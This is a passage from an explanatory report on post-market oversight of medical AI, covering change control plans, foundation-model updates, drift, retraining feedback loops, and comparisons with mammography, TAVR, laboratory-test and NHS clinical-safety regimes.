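Foundation models add another company, the model's developer, to the chain. Applied Clinical Trials reports that even if the developer gave the FDA information about its model, the company selling the device would still have to show that the device is safe. That is reasonable, since the device company chose the model and can test the finished product. But it usually can't inspect the training data or correct the model itself. If the model sometimes copies a number wrongly, the developer may be the only one who has seen the same mistake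 in other companies' products. Unless the device company hears about it, it has little chance of warning the hospital.

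## What happens when the system changes

If a developer learns that its sepsis alarm scores patients over 80 too low, it will want to fix the alarm as well as warn hospitals. Once the alarm is fixed, the FDA's review, the hospital's silent trial and the nurses' training will all have been based on an older version.

Updates by the developer are only one source of change. Suppose the alarm also uses another company's foundation model to pick out signs of infection in nurses' notes. Its performance can then change in four ways, each of which causes different trouble for the three checks:

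| Change | Example | Device review | Hospital accreditation | User credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned update | The developer retrains the alarm on more patients over 80 | The FDA assessed an earlier version | The hospital's tests and alert level may no longer fit | Training covered the old version's mistakes |
| Foundation model update | The supplier replaces the model that reads the notes | The developer may not know that anything changed | The hospital can't see the change or refuse it | Staff may see nothing different on the screen |
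| Learning from local data | The alarm retrains every month on the hospital's own patients | Every hospital ends up with its own version | The hospital takes on part of the developer's job | Experience at one hospital may mislead at the next |
| Drift | A new virus brings in many patients with fevers and fast pulses | There is nothing to submit, because the software is the same | Performance can fall between surveys | Habits slowly go out of date |

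Medical AI devices still rarely learn from local data, because developers generally lock them after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after sale. Drift has already affected sepsis alarms. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that alert patterns changed at hospitals during the first wave of COVID-19, and that one hospital temporarily disabled its alerts.

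### Agreeing on updates in advance

An optional predetermined change control plan lets a developer make changes that the FDA has considered in advance without a new submission for each one. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, but Congress did not provide a legal basis for them until December 2022, in *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

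Under the statute, the device must be safe and effective even if the developer never makes any of the planned changes, so the developer can't sell a weak alarm by promising to improve it later.

A plan has three parts. For the sepsis alarm, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications lists what will change. The developer will retrain the model on more patients over 80, at most twice a year, with the aim of catching at least 75% of sepsis cases in that group. Every hospital will get the same version.
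2. The modification protocol sets out how the developer will make, test and release each change. The test patients must come from several hospitals, and the developer must keep their records apart from the training data. The new version must do no worse in younger patients. The protocol also explains how the developer will tell users about the update, monitor it, and return to the old version if necessary.
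3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Catching more cases in patients over 80 may also mean more false alerts, for example, and another planned change might add to them.

If the new version passes its tests, the developer records the results and releases it without a new submission. If it fails, the developer must record the failure and hold the change back, unless it can resolve the problem and pass a new test (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). A developer that departs from the plan risks enforcement action, including seizure of the product.

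The FDA judges the plan for changing a device but leaves the developer to judge the result. That falls a little short of assurance, which requires someone other than the developer to judge the evidence. The plan's pass marks therefore have to be strict, because the FDA may not look at the device again before patients depend on the new version.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists some of the guidance's examples of what a plan can and cannot cover. A developer may retrain a patient monitor to raise fewer false alarms, but needs a new submission to claim that it predicts something new. The maker of a skin-lesion tool may add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but may not use a plan to add heat imaging or to offer the tool directly to patients. Plans can cover automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, as long as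 the intended use stays the same. European Union law has a similar exception, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, in that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance.

A lung-scan program called Fibresolve has gone through such an update. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only CT scans, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The program's developers were among the researchers. The study required evidence that version 2's sensitivity and specificity were each less than 10 percentage points below version 1's, and version 2 met that standard. Sensitivity rose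 from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, though both gains could be due to chance.

The two versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients. The published rates imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. An update can therefore improve overall accuracy and still be wrong about some patients the old version got right.

The test also used patient records from 2005 to 2018, so it can't show how well either version works for patients today. With a 10-point margin, a developer who compared each version only with the previous one could pass every time while small losses added up to a large one. Fibresolve's developers avoided this by comparing version 2 with the version the FDA had authorized.

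Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, though the counts conflict. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices in 2024 alone (16.7%), and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 in radiology alone in 2025. The last two figures total 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so either the studies counted differently or at least one is wrong. The radiology team had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its device summaries for 9 of 34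 devices, so errors would be easy to make.

Nobody has established why so few developers use the plans. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that a plan takes substantial work at the start and may not save time later. The plans also seem to do little about drift. In the radiology study, the public summaries contained no mention of continuous monitoring and no threshold for how much drift would trigger retraining.

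### When the foundation model changes

A change control plan works best when the developer knows what it will change. With a foundation model, the supplier decides what changes, and one product name can cover several versions. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) notes that "GPT-4" referred to a series of releases that behaved quite differently, so studies of GPT-4 may not all have tested the same version.

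Several studies have tried to measure how much chatbots' clinical answers change over time. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots the same 12 multiple-choice questions in April 2024 and March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer to four of them, Copilot to five and Gemini to seven. The number of answers that matched the guidelines rose from eight to ten for both ChatGPT and Copilot, and from five to six for Gemini, but some individual answers got worse.

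Updates may not explain all of those changes, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, researchers asked each model four times for a treatment recommendation in each of 107 cancer cases. On average, the later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o. ChatGPT's four changes out of 12 thyroid questions (33%) are only slightly above GPT-4o's rate. Gemini's seven (58%) are harder to explain by this variation, and Gemini is the only one of the three models for which the thyroid study lists two versions.

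A newer model may not be better. In the cancer study, GPT-5.2 agreed with the hospital's cancer specialists in 68.2% of cases, while the older GPT-4o agreed in 72.9%. The difference is only five patients, so it could be chance.

*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* provides firmer evidence of a shift. GPT-4 judged patients' outcomes from the same centre's data in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. Its agreement, sensitivity and specificity all differed across the three dates by more than chance would explain.

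Safety behaviour can change too. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell by about 8 percentage points per year after 2022, to less than 1% by 2025. A clinic that relied on a chatbot to tell patients to see a doctor could have lost that reminder without changing anything itself.

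Developers can ask a supplier for a fixed, dated version of a model, but that version may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o. The two months gave opposite results, and the researchers concluded that the model had changed without notice. This is one case from outside medicine, and only the supplier can inspect its servers to confirm it. Developers have more control if they run an open model on their own computers, as *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests.

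Innolitics has proposed since 2024 that developers rerun a fixed set of test cases every night to catch unannounced changes. Ordinary variation in the answers limits what this can detect. If 20% of the answers to 1,000 cases normally differ from the originals, the developer should expect about 200 differences a night, give or take 25. An update that changed another 1% of answers would go unnoticed within that range. The method would work much better for a narrow task where answers rarely vary, such as copying a blood sugar reading.

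In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how developers should detect these updates and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. It also suggests voluntary files on foundation models, which could help, although a device developer would need the supplier's permission to refer to one. According to Innolitics, a file could describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, how it fails in healthcare, and how well it works for different patient groups. It could also include a commitment to give notice of updates.

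That commitment may be the most useful item for a device developer, because the rest of the file describes the model only as it was on the day of filing. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A large device company could demand notice in its contract, while a small one probably has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### Less proof before sale

If the FDA accepts more uncertainty before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards, much will depend on how good the monitoring is. Arnold & Porter say the agency is considering three kinds: periodically repeating the competency tests, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA's involvement in an update could range from none, with the developer only documenting the change, to authorizing it in advance.

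Lenz notes that current quality rules require new verification when a product's design changes, but a generative AI product may drift without a design change. Periodic re-testing would fill this gap. However, repeating the same test cases can reveal only changes in the software. If the patients have changed instead, the scores will stay the same, so the FDA would also need the reviews of real outputs.

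It is unclear whether the FDA could enforce this bargain. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The Congressional Research Service says Congress has ordered the agency to report on what changes to its powers it needs to oversee AI devices after deployment. Lenz also recalls that the FDA has offered to accept later data in place of earlier proof for other devices, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. Its caution is understandable, because unless it can demand the monitoring results and act quickly on bad ones, it would be giving up evidence before sale in return for a promise it could not enforce.

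### Learning from patients the alarm has helped

Hospitals have the latest data on their own patients and could use them to update an alarm, but a working alarm changes those data. Suppose it gives a patient a high score, the nurse calls a doctor, and early antibiotics prevent sepsis. The patient's record then contains worrying signs but no sepsis. A model retrained on many such records will associate those signs with a low risk of sepsis.

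*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated this problem with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at two health systems. The models predicted death and acute kidney injury.

| What the hospital does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
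| Uses a kidney model, then builds a new model that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Introduces both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, adds that the loss from retraining was measured with sensitivity fixed at 90%, so the retrained model gave more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. For example, if a sepsis alarm's specificity fell from 90% to 75%, it would give 2.5 times as many false alarms. The second and third scenarios mean that a hospital's sepsis alarm could get worse even if nobody changed it, because another department's software had changed who got treated.

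These results are simulated, so they depend on assumptions about how often staff act on a prediction and how often that helps. No published study seems to have repeated the test with a live system. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) still described the threat as "under-recognised". The closest evidence from live use is Wong and colleagues' finding that sepsis rates did not change significantly after hospitals switched on Epic's second model. That suggests the alarm did little to distort its own data there, but it may also mean that the alarm prevented little sepsis, and a more effective alarm would distort the records more.

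Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it there. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid also urges health systems to track which patients the predictions affected. The cleanest training data would come from patients whose scores nobody saw, but a hospital that trusts the model won't want to hide its scores from the staff.

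An accreditor that rewarded frequent local retraining could therefore make alarms worse. It would do better to ask whether the hospital records who saw each score and what they did about it.

### Twelve versions between surveys

Suppose the developer updates the sepsis alarm every three months. Most of medicine's checks last much longer than that:

| Check | How long it lasts | Versions in that time |
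|---|---|---|
| AI licence with yearly re-testing | 1 year | 4 |
| Hospital privileges | 2 years | 8 |
| Hospital accreditation | 3 years | 12 |
| Ten-year user certificate | 10 years | 40 |
| FDA clearance | No expiry date | No limit |

If each version had a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one would be 22% over the accreditation cycle and 55% over the life of the certificate (1 − 0.98ⁿ, where *n* is the number of versions). A surveyor who visits every three years can see only one version in use. The surveyor can learn about the other 11 only by checking how the hospital handled them, including who tested each update and whether anyone had the power to refuse it.

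Testing every version takes a lot of work. Software can match scores to diagnoses, but clinicians have to read patients' charts to decide who really had sepsis. Published costs are hard to find, so this estimate uses a hypothetical hospital that reviews 300 charts a quarter to test one tool, 100 of them from patients with sepsis. At 15 minutes a chart, the review takes 75 hours, or $7,500 if a reviewer costs $100 an hour. A hospital with 20 such tools would need about three full-time reviewers, at $600,000 a year. It would also need someone to maintain the data and investigate bad results.

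Even this would reliably catch only large changes. If the alarm's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, a comparison of two quarters with 100 sepsis cases each would detect the fall less than half the time. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year would see about five before the next version arrived, so it could not measure any version's miss rate on its own.

The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA not to make monitoring "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", 24x7 Magazine reported. These numbers support its concern. The developer could do much of the work once by pooling results from its customers after each update. Each hospital could then track a few simple figures, such as the number of alerts per 100 patients. A sudden jump would show up within days without chart review, though the hospital would still have to find the cause.

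### What a credential certifies after an update

A nurse's knowledge of sepsis stays useful longer than knowledge of one sepsis alarm's mistakes. Suppose a nurse earned a certificate on a version of the alarm that scored patients over 80 too low. After the developer fixes the problem, the nurse may waste time double-checking those patients. If the new version instead scores patients on a certain heart drug too low, the nurse has no reason to suspect those scores. The certificate is still valid, but it is no longer evidence that the nurse can catch the alarm's errors.

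Users may not hear about an update. In Dabek and colleagues' study, 74% of change control plans publicly reported how developers would notify users. Of these, 70% involved changing the label or instructions, but only 33% included a notice in the software itself. A nurse on a night shift is unlikely to reread the instructions and could miss an update announced only there.

Retraining everyone for every version would be wasteful. An hour's training each quarter for 500 nurses would take 2,000 hours a year, about the working time of one full-time nurse, and many updates would barely affect them. The developer could instead identify the updates that change which patients the alarm gets wrong. Before such an update, the hospital could give staff a few practice cases that the old and new versions score differently. The certificate would cover named versions and lapse when one of these updates was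 installed, even if its printed expiry date had not passed.

### Freezing a version

A hospital could avoid many of these problems by refusing updates. Its test results would still apply to the alarm in use, and its staff would have time to learn the alarm's faults. But patients and medical knowledge would still change.

Refusing updates can also mean missing large improvements. Epic's second sepsis model beat the first at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* compares GPT-4o's treatment recommendations for four cancer cases in August 2024 and a year later. Its average score rose from 0.5 to 0.88. A hospital that had frozen the 2024 version would have missed this gain, though four cases chosen by the researchers can't show how large it would be for other patients.

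Giving a frozen language model the latest guidelines to read only partly brings its answers up to date. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. Even when given the new guidance, the models recognized revisions more often than they fully applied them, by 20.1 percentage points in the strongest model.

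Updates break some things that worked. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge search results. In one comparison, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgments that the older model had got right, while moving back lost 21.8% of those that the newer model had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that predicts these losses in every setting, so developers have to test for them.

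How long a hospital should test an update before using it depends partly on how soon anyone would notice a bad one. Suppose a hospital treats 100 sepsis patients a quarter. Nine in ten updates to its sepsis alarm let it catch eight more of them, and the tenth makes it miss 30 more. Testing every update silently for a quarter would delay the good ones, leading to an average of 7.2 missed cases per update (0.9 × 8). Installing updates immediately would lead to an average of three missed cases per update (0.1 × 30) for each quarter that a bad version stays in use. Even if the silent test caught every bad update, it would prevent more missed cases than it caused only if a bad version would otherwise run for more than about seven months.

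A shorter trial makes waiting much easier to justify. Thirty similar hospitals could pool their patients and collect the same number of sepsis cases in about three days. Waiting that long would lead, on average, to one missed case for every four hospitals. Each hospital would still need to check that the update suited its own patients. A hospital might reasonably install a fix for a known danger sooner, such as the low scores in patients over 80, as long as it can return to the old version the same day.

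## How medicine combines and divides the checks

No hospital can thoroughly test every update to every tool, so developers, hospitals and clinicians have to divide the work. Medicine has done this in several ways, and four of its arrangements have run for more than a decade:

| | Mammography (US) | Heart valves placed by catheter (US) | Tests a laboratory develops itself (US) | Health software (England) |
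|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the product | The FDA, then a physicist who tests each machine every year | The FDA | The laboratory | The manufacturer |
| Who checks the institution | An accreditor and government inspectors | Medicare, as a condition of payment | Medicare's agency or an accreditor | The institution's own safety officer |
| What the person needs | Training and a minimum number of readings | Experience with the procedure | Qualifications that depend on the job | No special check for ordinary users |
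| Evidence from practice | Each clinic's audit of its results | A national registry | Samples with known answers | Logs of hazards and incidents |

### Mammography

A mammogram can miss a cancer because the machine gives a poor image, the technologist positions the breast badly, or the radiologist overlooks a visible tumour. The American College of Radiology began accrediting mammography clinics in 1987, but accreditation was voluntary, like the Joint Commission's AI certification today. Congress made it compulsory in the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992. Since October 1994, nearly every American clinic has needed an FDA certificate to perform mammograms.

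To keep its certificate, a clinic must pass checks on its machines, images and staff:

- A medical physicist tests each machine every year. Between visits, staff X-ray a phantom, a block with artificial specks, fibres and lumps inside, to see whether these show up.
- An accreditor reviews a sample of the clinic's real mammograms every three years, and government inspectors visit every year.
- Radiologists need training in mammography and must read at least 960 examinations every two years. Before they read a new type of image, such as 3D mammograms, they need eight hours of training in it.
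- The clinic follows up every suspicious mammogram and compares the biopsy result with the radiologist's report. It reviews the results each year, both overall and for each radiologist.

The rules also assign each job to someone. A lead radiologist is responsible for the whole quality programme, and a named technologist is responsible for the routine tests. If poor images have put women at serious risk, the FDA can order the clinic to notify them.

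The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, evaluated the law in *Mammography Services: Impact of Federal Legislation on Quality, Access, and Health Outcomes* (1997) and found that quality had improved and access had not noticeably suffered. A 2006 follow-up by the office, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, found enough capacity nationwide but possible shortages in some places. It is hard to say how many lives the law has saved, because it applied to almost all clinics at once and breast cancer treatment was improving in the same years.

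The law probably improved the images more than it improved how radiologists read them. In *Variability in the Interpretation of Screening Mammograms by US Radiologists* (1996), Beam, Layde and Sullivan gave 108 radiologists from accredited centres the same mammograms from 79 women. The share of cancers caught varied by at least 40 percentage points between radiologists. The study came too early to show the law's full effect, but it shows that radiologists can read identical images very differently.

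The audit was supposed to identify radiologists who read mammograms poorly, but for decades clinics only had to follow up the mammograms that the radiologist had called suspicious. The audit could easily miss a cancer that the radiologist overlooked, just as a nurse who only responds to alerts can miss the sepsis cases that the alarm didn't flag. Since September 2024, clinics have also had to calculate how many cancers they find per 1,000 women screened. A radiologist who overlooks many cancers should have a low rate. However, American radiologists find only about five cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms, so one who reads the minimum of 480 a year will find two or three. With so few cases, it would take many years to tell whether a low rate was due to poor reading or chance.

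The FDA proposed that change in March 2019, five and a half years before it took effect. A sepsis alarm updated quarterly would go through 22 versions in that time. The law also covers only one kind of examination, and Congress won't write a separate law for each of the more than 1,600 devices on the FDA's AI list. The parts of the law most worth copying are the separate tests of machine, clinic and reader, and the rule that someone must find out what happened to the patient.

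### Heart valves placed by catheter

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Surgeons used to replace the valve by opening the chest. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), a doctor instead threads a folded valve through a blood vessel, usually starting at the groin.

The FDA reviews the valve, but Medicare has controlled where doctors may use it by deciding when to pay. Under CMS's *National Coverage Determination (NCD)*, the valve had to have premarket approval and the patient had to be under the care of a heart team. Medicare began paying in 2012 under "coverage with evidence development", which covers a treatment while doctors collect more data on it. Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR* adds that the rules required participation in an audited national registry and minimum numbers of procedures.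 From 2019, an established hospital generally had to replace at least 50 aortic valves a year, including at least 20 by catheter.

The registry let researchers test whether those minimums made sense. Vemulapalli, Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Volume and Outcomes for Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement*, analyzed procedures from 2015 to 2017. HealthDay (2019) reports that there were 113,662 procedures at 555 hospitals, and that about 85% of the procedures were done through the groin. Among patients who had the groin procedure, 3.19% at the lowest-volume hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 2.66% at the highest-volume ones, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. That is about one extra death for every 190 patients. The gap was almost as large when the team left out each hospital's first year, so beginners' mistakes don't explain most of it.

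Hospitals may improve with practice, but better hospitals may also attract more patients, and the study can't separate the two explanations. If only the second is true, forcing a small hospital to do more procedures would not save lives. Two professional bodies that run the registry also paid for the research, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

A volume minimum is a crude measure, but a small hospital's death rate is hardly more informative. Hospitals in the lowest-volume group averaged 27 procedures a year. At that volume, a hospital with a death rate of 3.19% would have no deaths in 42% of years (0.9681²⁷). If it were as safe as the largest hospitals, it would have none in 48% of years. Medicare couldn't use one year's deaths to tell whether a small hospital was as safe as the largest ones, but it can easily count procedures.

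The main objection to minimums is that they keep the treatment from patients who live far from a large hospital. Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules* reported that three California physicians asked Medicare to reconsider its rules, which they thought needlessly stopped smaller hospitals from offering an alternative to open surgery. When Medicare proposed lower minimums in 2019, specialist societies objected that patients did worse at hospitals that performed fewer procedures, according to RevCycleIntelligence.

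By 2026 the societies had softened their position. ACC, SCAI and STS (2026), which represent cardiologists and heart surgeons, wrote to Medicare in July about an analysis of more than 350,000 procedures from 2020 to 2023. Doctors who did fewer than 15 a year had modestly worse results than those who did more than 37, with one extra bad outcome for every 143 to 250 patients. Results improved steadily with experience, with no obvious cutoff. Medicare had proposed a minimum of 15 a year for each doctor, which about a third of doctors did not meet. The societies asked Medicare to put more weight on each hospital's results and less on strict minimums.

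Medicare's June proposal had gone further on hospitals. It would have dropped their minimums altogether and did not explicitly require a registry, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). The Heart Valve Disease Policy Task Force (2026), a group of clinicians and patient advocates, supported ending the hospital minimums. The societies wanted to keep the registry compulsory. They warned that a hospital could concentrate on patients for whom Medicare no longer required data, leaving gaps in the national record. The societies run the registry and so have an interest in keeping it compulsory, but their warning is sound, because hospitals with poor results would have the most reason to leave a voluntary registry, and regulators would then learn least about them.

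Rules about who may perform a procedure can also protect the specialties they name. For example, the head of a heart programme at Essentia Health asked Medicare to let vascular surgeons serve as operators (CMS, *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) View Public Comments*, 2026).

The final decision came in September. Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026) reports that Medicare stopped requiring further evidence for patients with symptoms and began covering patients without symptoms, though it still requires evidence for them. A trial of 901 patients prompted the extension, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026). Zenopa's account doesn't mention what happened to the volume minimums.

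Medicare therefore relaxed a requirement after evidence had accumulated, and kept it where the treatment was new. A similar rule for the sepsis alarm could require hospitals to report every use to a registry for the first year, then less often if the results were good. Because the registry would count every use, analysts could calculate a rate of harm, which they can't do from the FDA's adverse event reports. But software changes much more often than the valves in a registry do, so reporting would have to restart after each major update to the alarm. Otherwise, the registry's results would describe a version that was no longer in use.

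Medicare would also need another way to enforce the rule. It can refuse to pay for a valve procedure, but a hospital earns no separate fee when its sepsis alarm goes off. Medicare would have to add the requirement to its general conditions for hospitals, where the only penalty is so severe that officials rarely use it.

### Laboratory tests

A laboratory can buy a test kit, which the FDA reviews as a device, or design and run its own test. These laboratory-developed tests have mostly reached patients without FDA review. Instead, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, oversees the laboratory under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA).

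CLIA divides the work according to who made the test. A laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared kit unchanged must verify that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy and precision. A laboratory that modifies a kit or develops its own test must establish those figures itself. For many common tests, an outside body also sends the laboratory blind test samples several times a year. The laboratory director is responsible for all of these checks.

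The same division would suit the sepsis alarm. A hospital that installs the FDA-cleared version would check that it performs as the developer claims on local patients. If the hospital retrains the alarm or builds its own, it would also have to do the developer's testing.

Laboratories can do this well. *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays for BRAF, EGFR, and KRAS Testing* (2018) compared tests for three cancer genes, using 6,897 results from such outside samples. Laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved ones were both more than 97% accurate. More than 60% of the laboratories with an approved kit had modified it, so the FDA's review no longer fully described the test they were using. But these were established tests, and laboratories may take more care with a sample when they know someone is grading them.

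Theranos showed how badly the arrangement can fail. The company ran most of its blood tests as laboratory-developed tests, so the FDA did not review them before patients relied on the results. CMS inspectors found serious problems at its California laboratory in late 2015, and the next year the company voided two years of results from its own machines. The institutional check caught the problems only after many patients had received unreliable results. CLIA inspectors also look mainly at whether a laboratory measures a substance correctly, and much less at whether the measurement helps doctors treat patients.

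The FDA had long maintained that laboratory-developed tests were devices but had chosen not to enforce most of its rules on them. In 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy in stages over four years. The agency argued that the tests had become more complex and that large companies now ran many of them for patients nationwide. It estimated that the rule would cost more than $1 billion a year. Laboratories sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The judge held that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, which Congress had put under CLIA. The FDA did not appeal.

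A House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026* (2026), would make that division permanent. According to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Congress Releases Full Text of 45-page CLIA Reform Bill* (2026), it would remove these tests from the legal definition of a device and leave them to CMS.

The ruling doesn't settle what happens when a hospital builds its own AI. A hospital could argue that a sepsis alarm it built is part of a service, because its doctors use it only to care for their own patients. The argument that software isn't a physical product is weaker than it looks, because Congress's exemption for some decision-support software implies that other software can be a device.

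RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a middle course that Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA head, proposed in JAMA Health Forum in 2026. Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. These models would be regulated, but not as commercial devices. The three experts RAPS interviewed supported the idea.

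The case for letting a teaching hospital use its own model without full FDA review is quite strong. The hospital has its own patients' records, specialists who can judge the output, and staff who can correct the model the week it fails. Full review might cost more than a model for one hospital is worth, and the hospital might then buy a commercial product that suits its patients less well.

One serious objection is that when the hospital is also the developer, nobody outside it has to judge the evidence unless the new rules require it, and a research team that has spent three years on a model is a poor judge of whether to switch it off. Another is that categories like this tend to grow. Laboratory-developed tests began as small-scale work for local doctors, and some now serve the whole country. An academic centre might start sharing its alarm with 40 affiliated hospitals, whose patients and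 staff are quite different from its own.

Congress could answer both objections by requiring outside testing, and by requiring FDA review once other institutions use a model. The testing could follow the example of laboratory medicine, where third parties already evaluate laboratories' accuracy. ADLM, a professional association for the field, has urged the FDA to have third parties do the same for AI devices. For the sepsis alarm, an outside body could send each hospital the same set of old patient records and compare the alarm's scores with what happened to the patients. This would catch a faulty model or a botched modification, but not a ward that ignores the alerts.

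The proposal would do little for the independent hospitals that buy AI and lack the staff to test it.

### England's two safety officers

England gives the maker and the hospital separate but matching duties. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to organizations that deploy it. An NHS guide for deploying organizations explains that both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They cover patient record systems and decision-support software, including products that are not medical devices.

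Each side must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who is responsible for managing the risks. Applied to the sepsis alarm, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer's officer lists the ways the alarm could harm someone in a hazard log, such as low scores in patients over 80. For each hazard, the log records how likely and how severe the harm is, and what the developer has done about it.
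2. The developer sets out in a safety case report why the remaining risk is acceptable, and gives the report and the log to the hospital.
3. The hospital's officer adds local hazards, such as a ward where nobody can answer an alert at night, and decides whether the hospital can control them.
4. Both keep their records up to date after the alarm goes live.

The handover of safety information from the developer to the deploying institution matters most. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide documents that let the deploying organization make its own informed risk assessment. American hospitals often have no right to see comparable documents. If the developer knows about the low scores, the hospital's officer should find them in the log before the alarm is switched on, without needing a lawsuit like Taylor's to establish a duty to warn.

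There is little published evidence on whether the standards prevent harm. They depend on both officers doing the job properly, and an officer at a small hospital might copy the developer's hazards into a new document and sign it without making a separate assessment. Both officers also work for organizations that want the software to go live. The hospital's officer can judge the developer's evidence from outside, but the standards don't require anyone outside the hospital to judge the hospital's evidence.

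The standards are also ageing. They date from 2012 and have had only minor updates since, according to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), a blog post by a safety consultancy. NHS England began a review in December 2024, and Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) lists the risks of AI among the reasons for it. Another reason, reported in HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards*, is that fewer developers now use the "waterfall" method, in which they finish designing, building and testing a product before they release it. A safety case written once for a finished product quickly goes out of date if the developer changes the software every few weeks.

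A public consultation ran from June 29 to September 11, 2026, and the responses will shape the revision, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The NHS has already relaxed one related requirement. Since April 2026, its assessment form for suppliers has no longer required the named safety officer to have taken the NHS's own training course, HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed* reports. This saves suppliers time but makes it harder for a hospital to judge the officer's competence.

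### What makes a combination work

Multiple checks are worthwhile only if each produces evidence that the others lack. A physicist's test of a mammography machine does not show how well the radiologist reads the images, but the clinic's audit can reveal a radiologist who reads perfect images poorly. A hospital officer who copies the developer's log adds almost no evidence, for the reason given in the earlier calculation on independent checks. An inspector could test for such copying by asking the hospital to name one hazard that the developer had not listed.

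Each task also needs one owner. A mammography clinic can't leave its routine tests to whoever is free, and a laboratory director can't blame the kit for a result that the laboratory never verified. Different tasks can have different owners, so the developer can answer for the alarm's accuracy and the hospital for the response. Problems start where their responsibilities meet, such as at the connection that carries laboratory results into the alarm. The contract should name who tests that connection, because otherwise each side can reasonably assume that the other does.

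Finally, the maker has to learn how its product performs in use. The valve registry is best for this because it follows patients after the procedure and has supplied evidence to regulators and researchers. The mammography audit is weaker because its results mostly stay in the clinic, so the company that built the machine learns little from them. In England, the developer gives its hazard log to the hospital, but the log protects patients elsewhere only if hospitals report failures back to the developer. If one hospital's nurses notice that the alarm does not sound for patients on a certain heart drug, the developer and the other 499 hospitals need to know within days.

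## Applying the scheme to general-purpose AI

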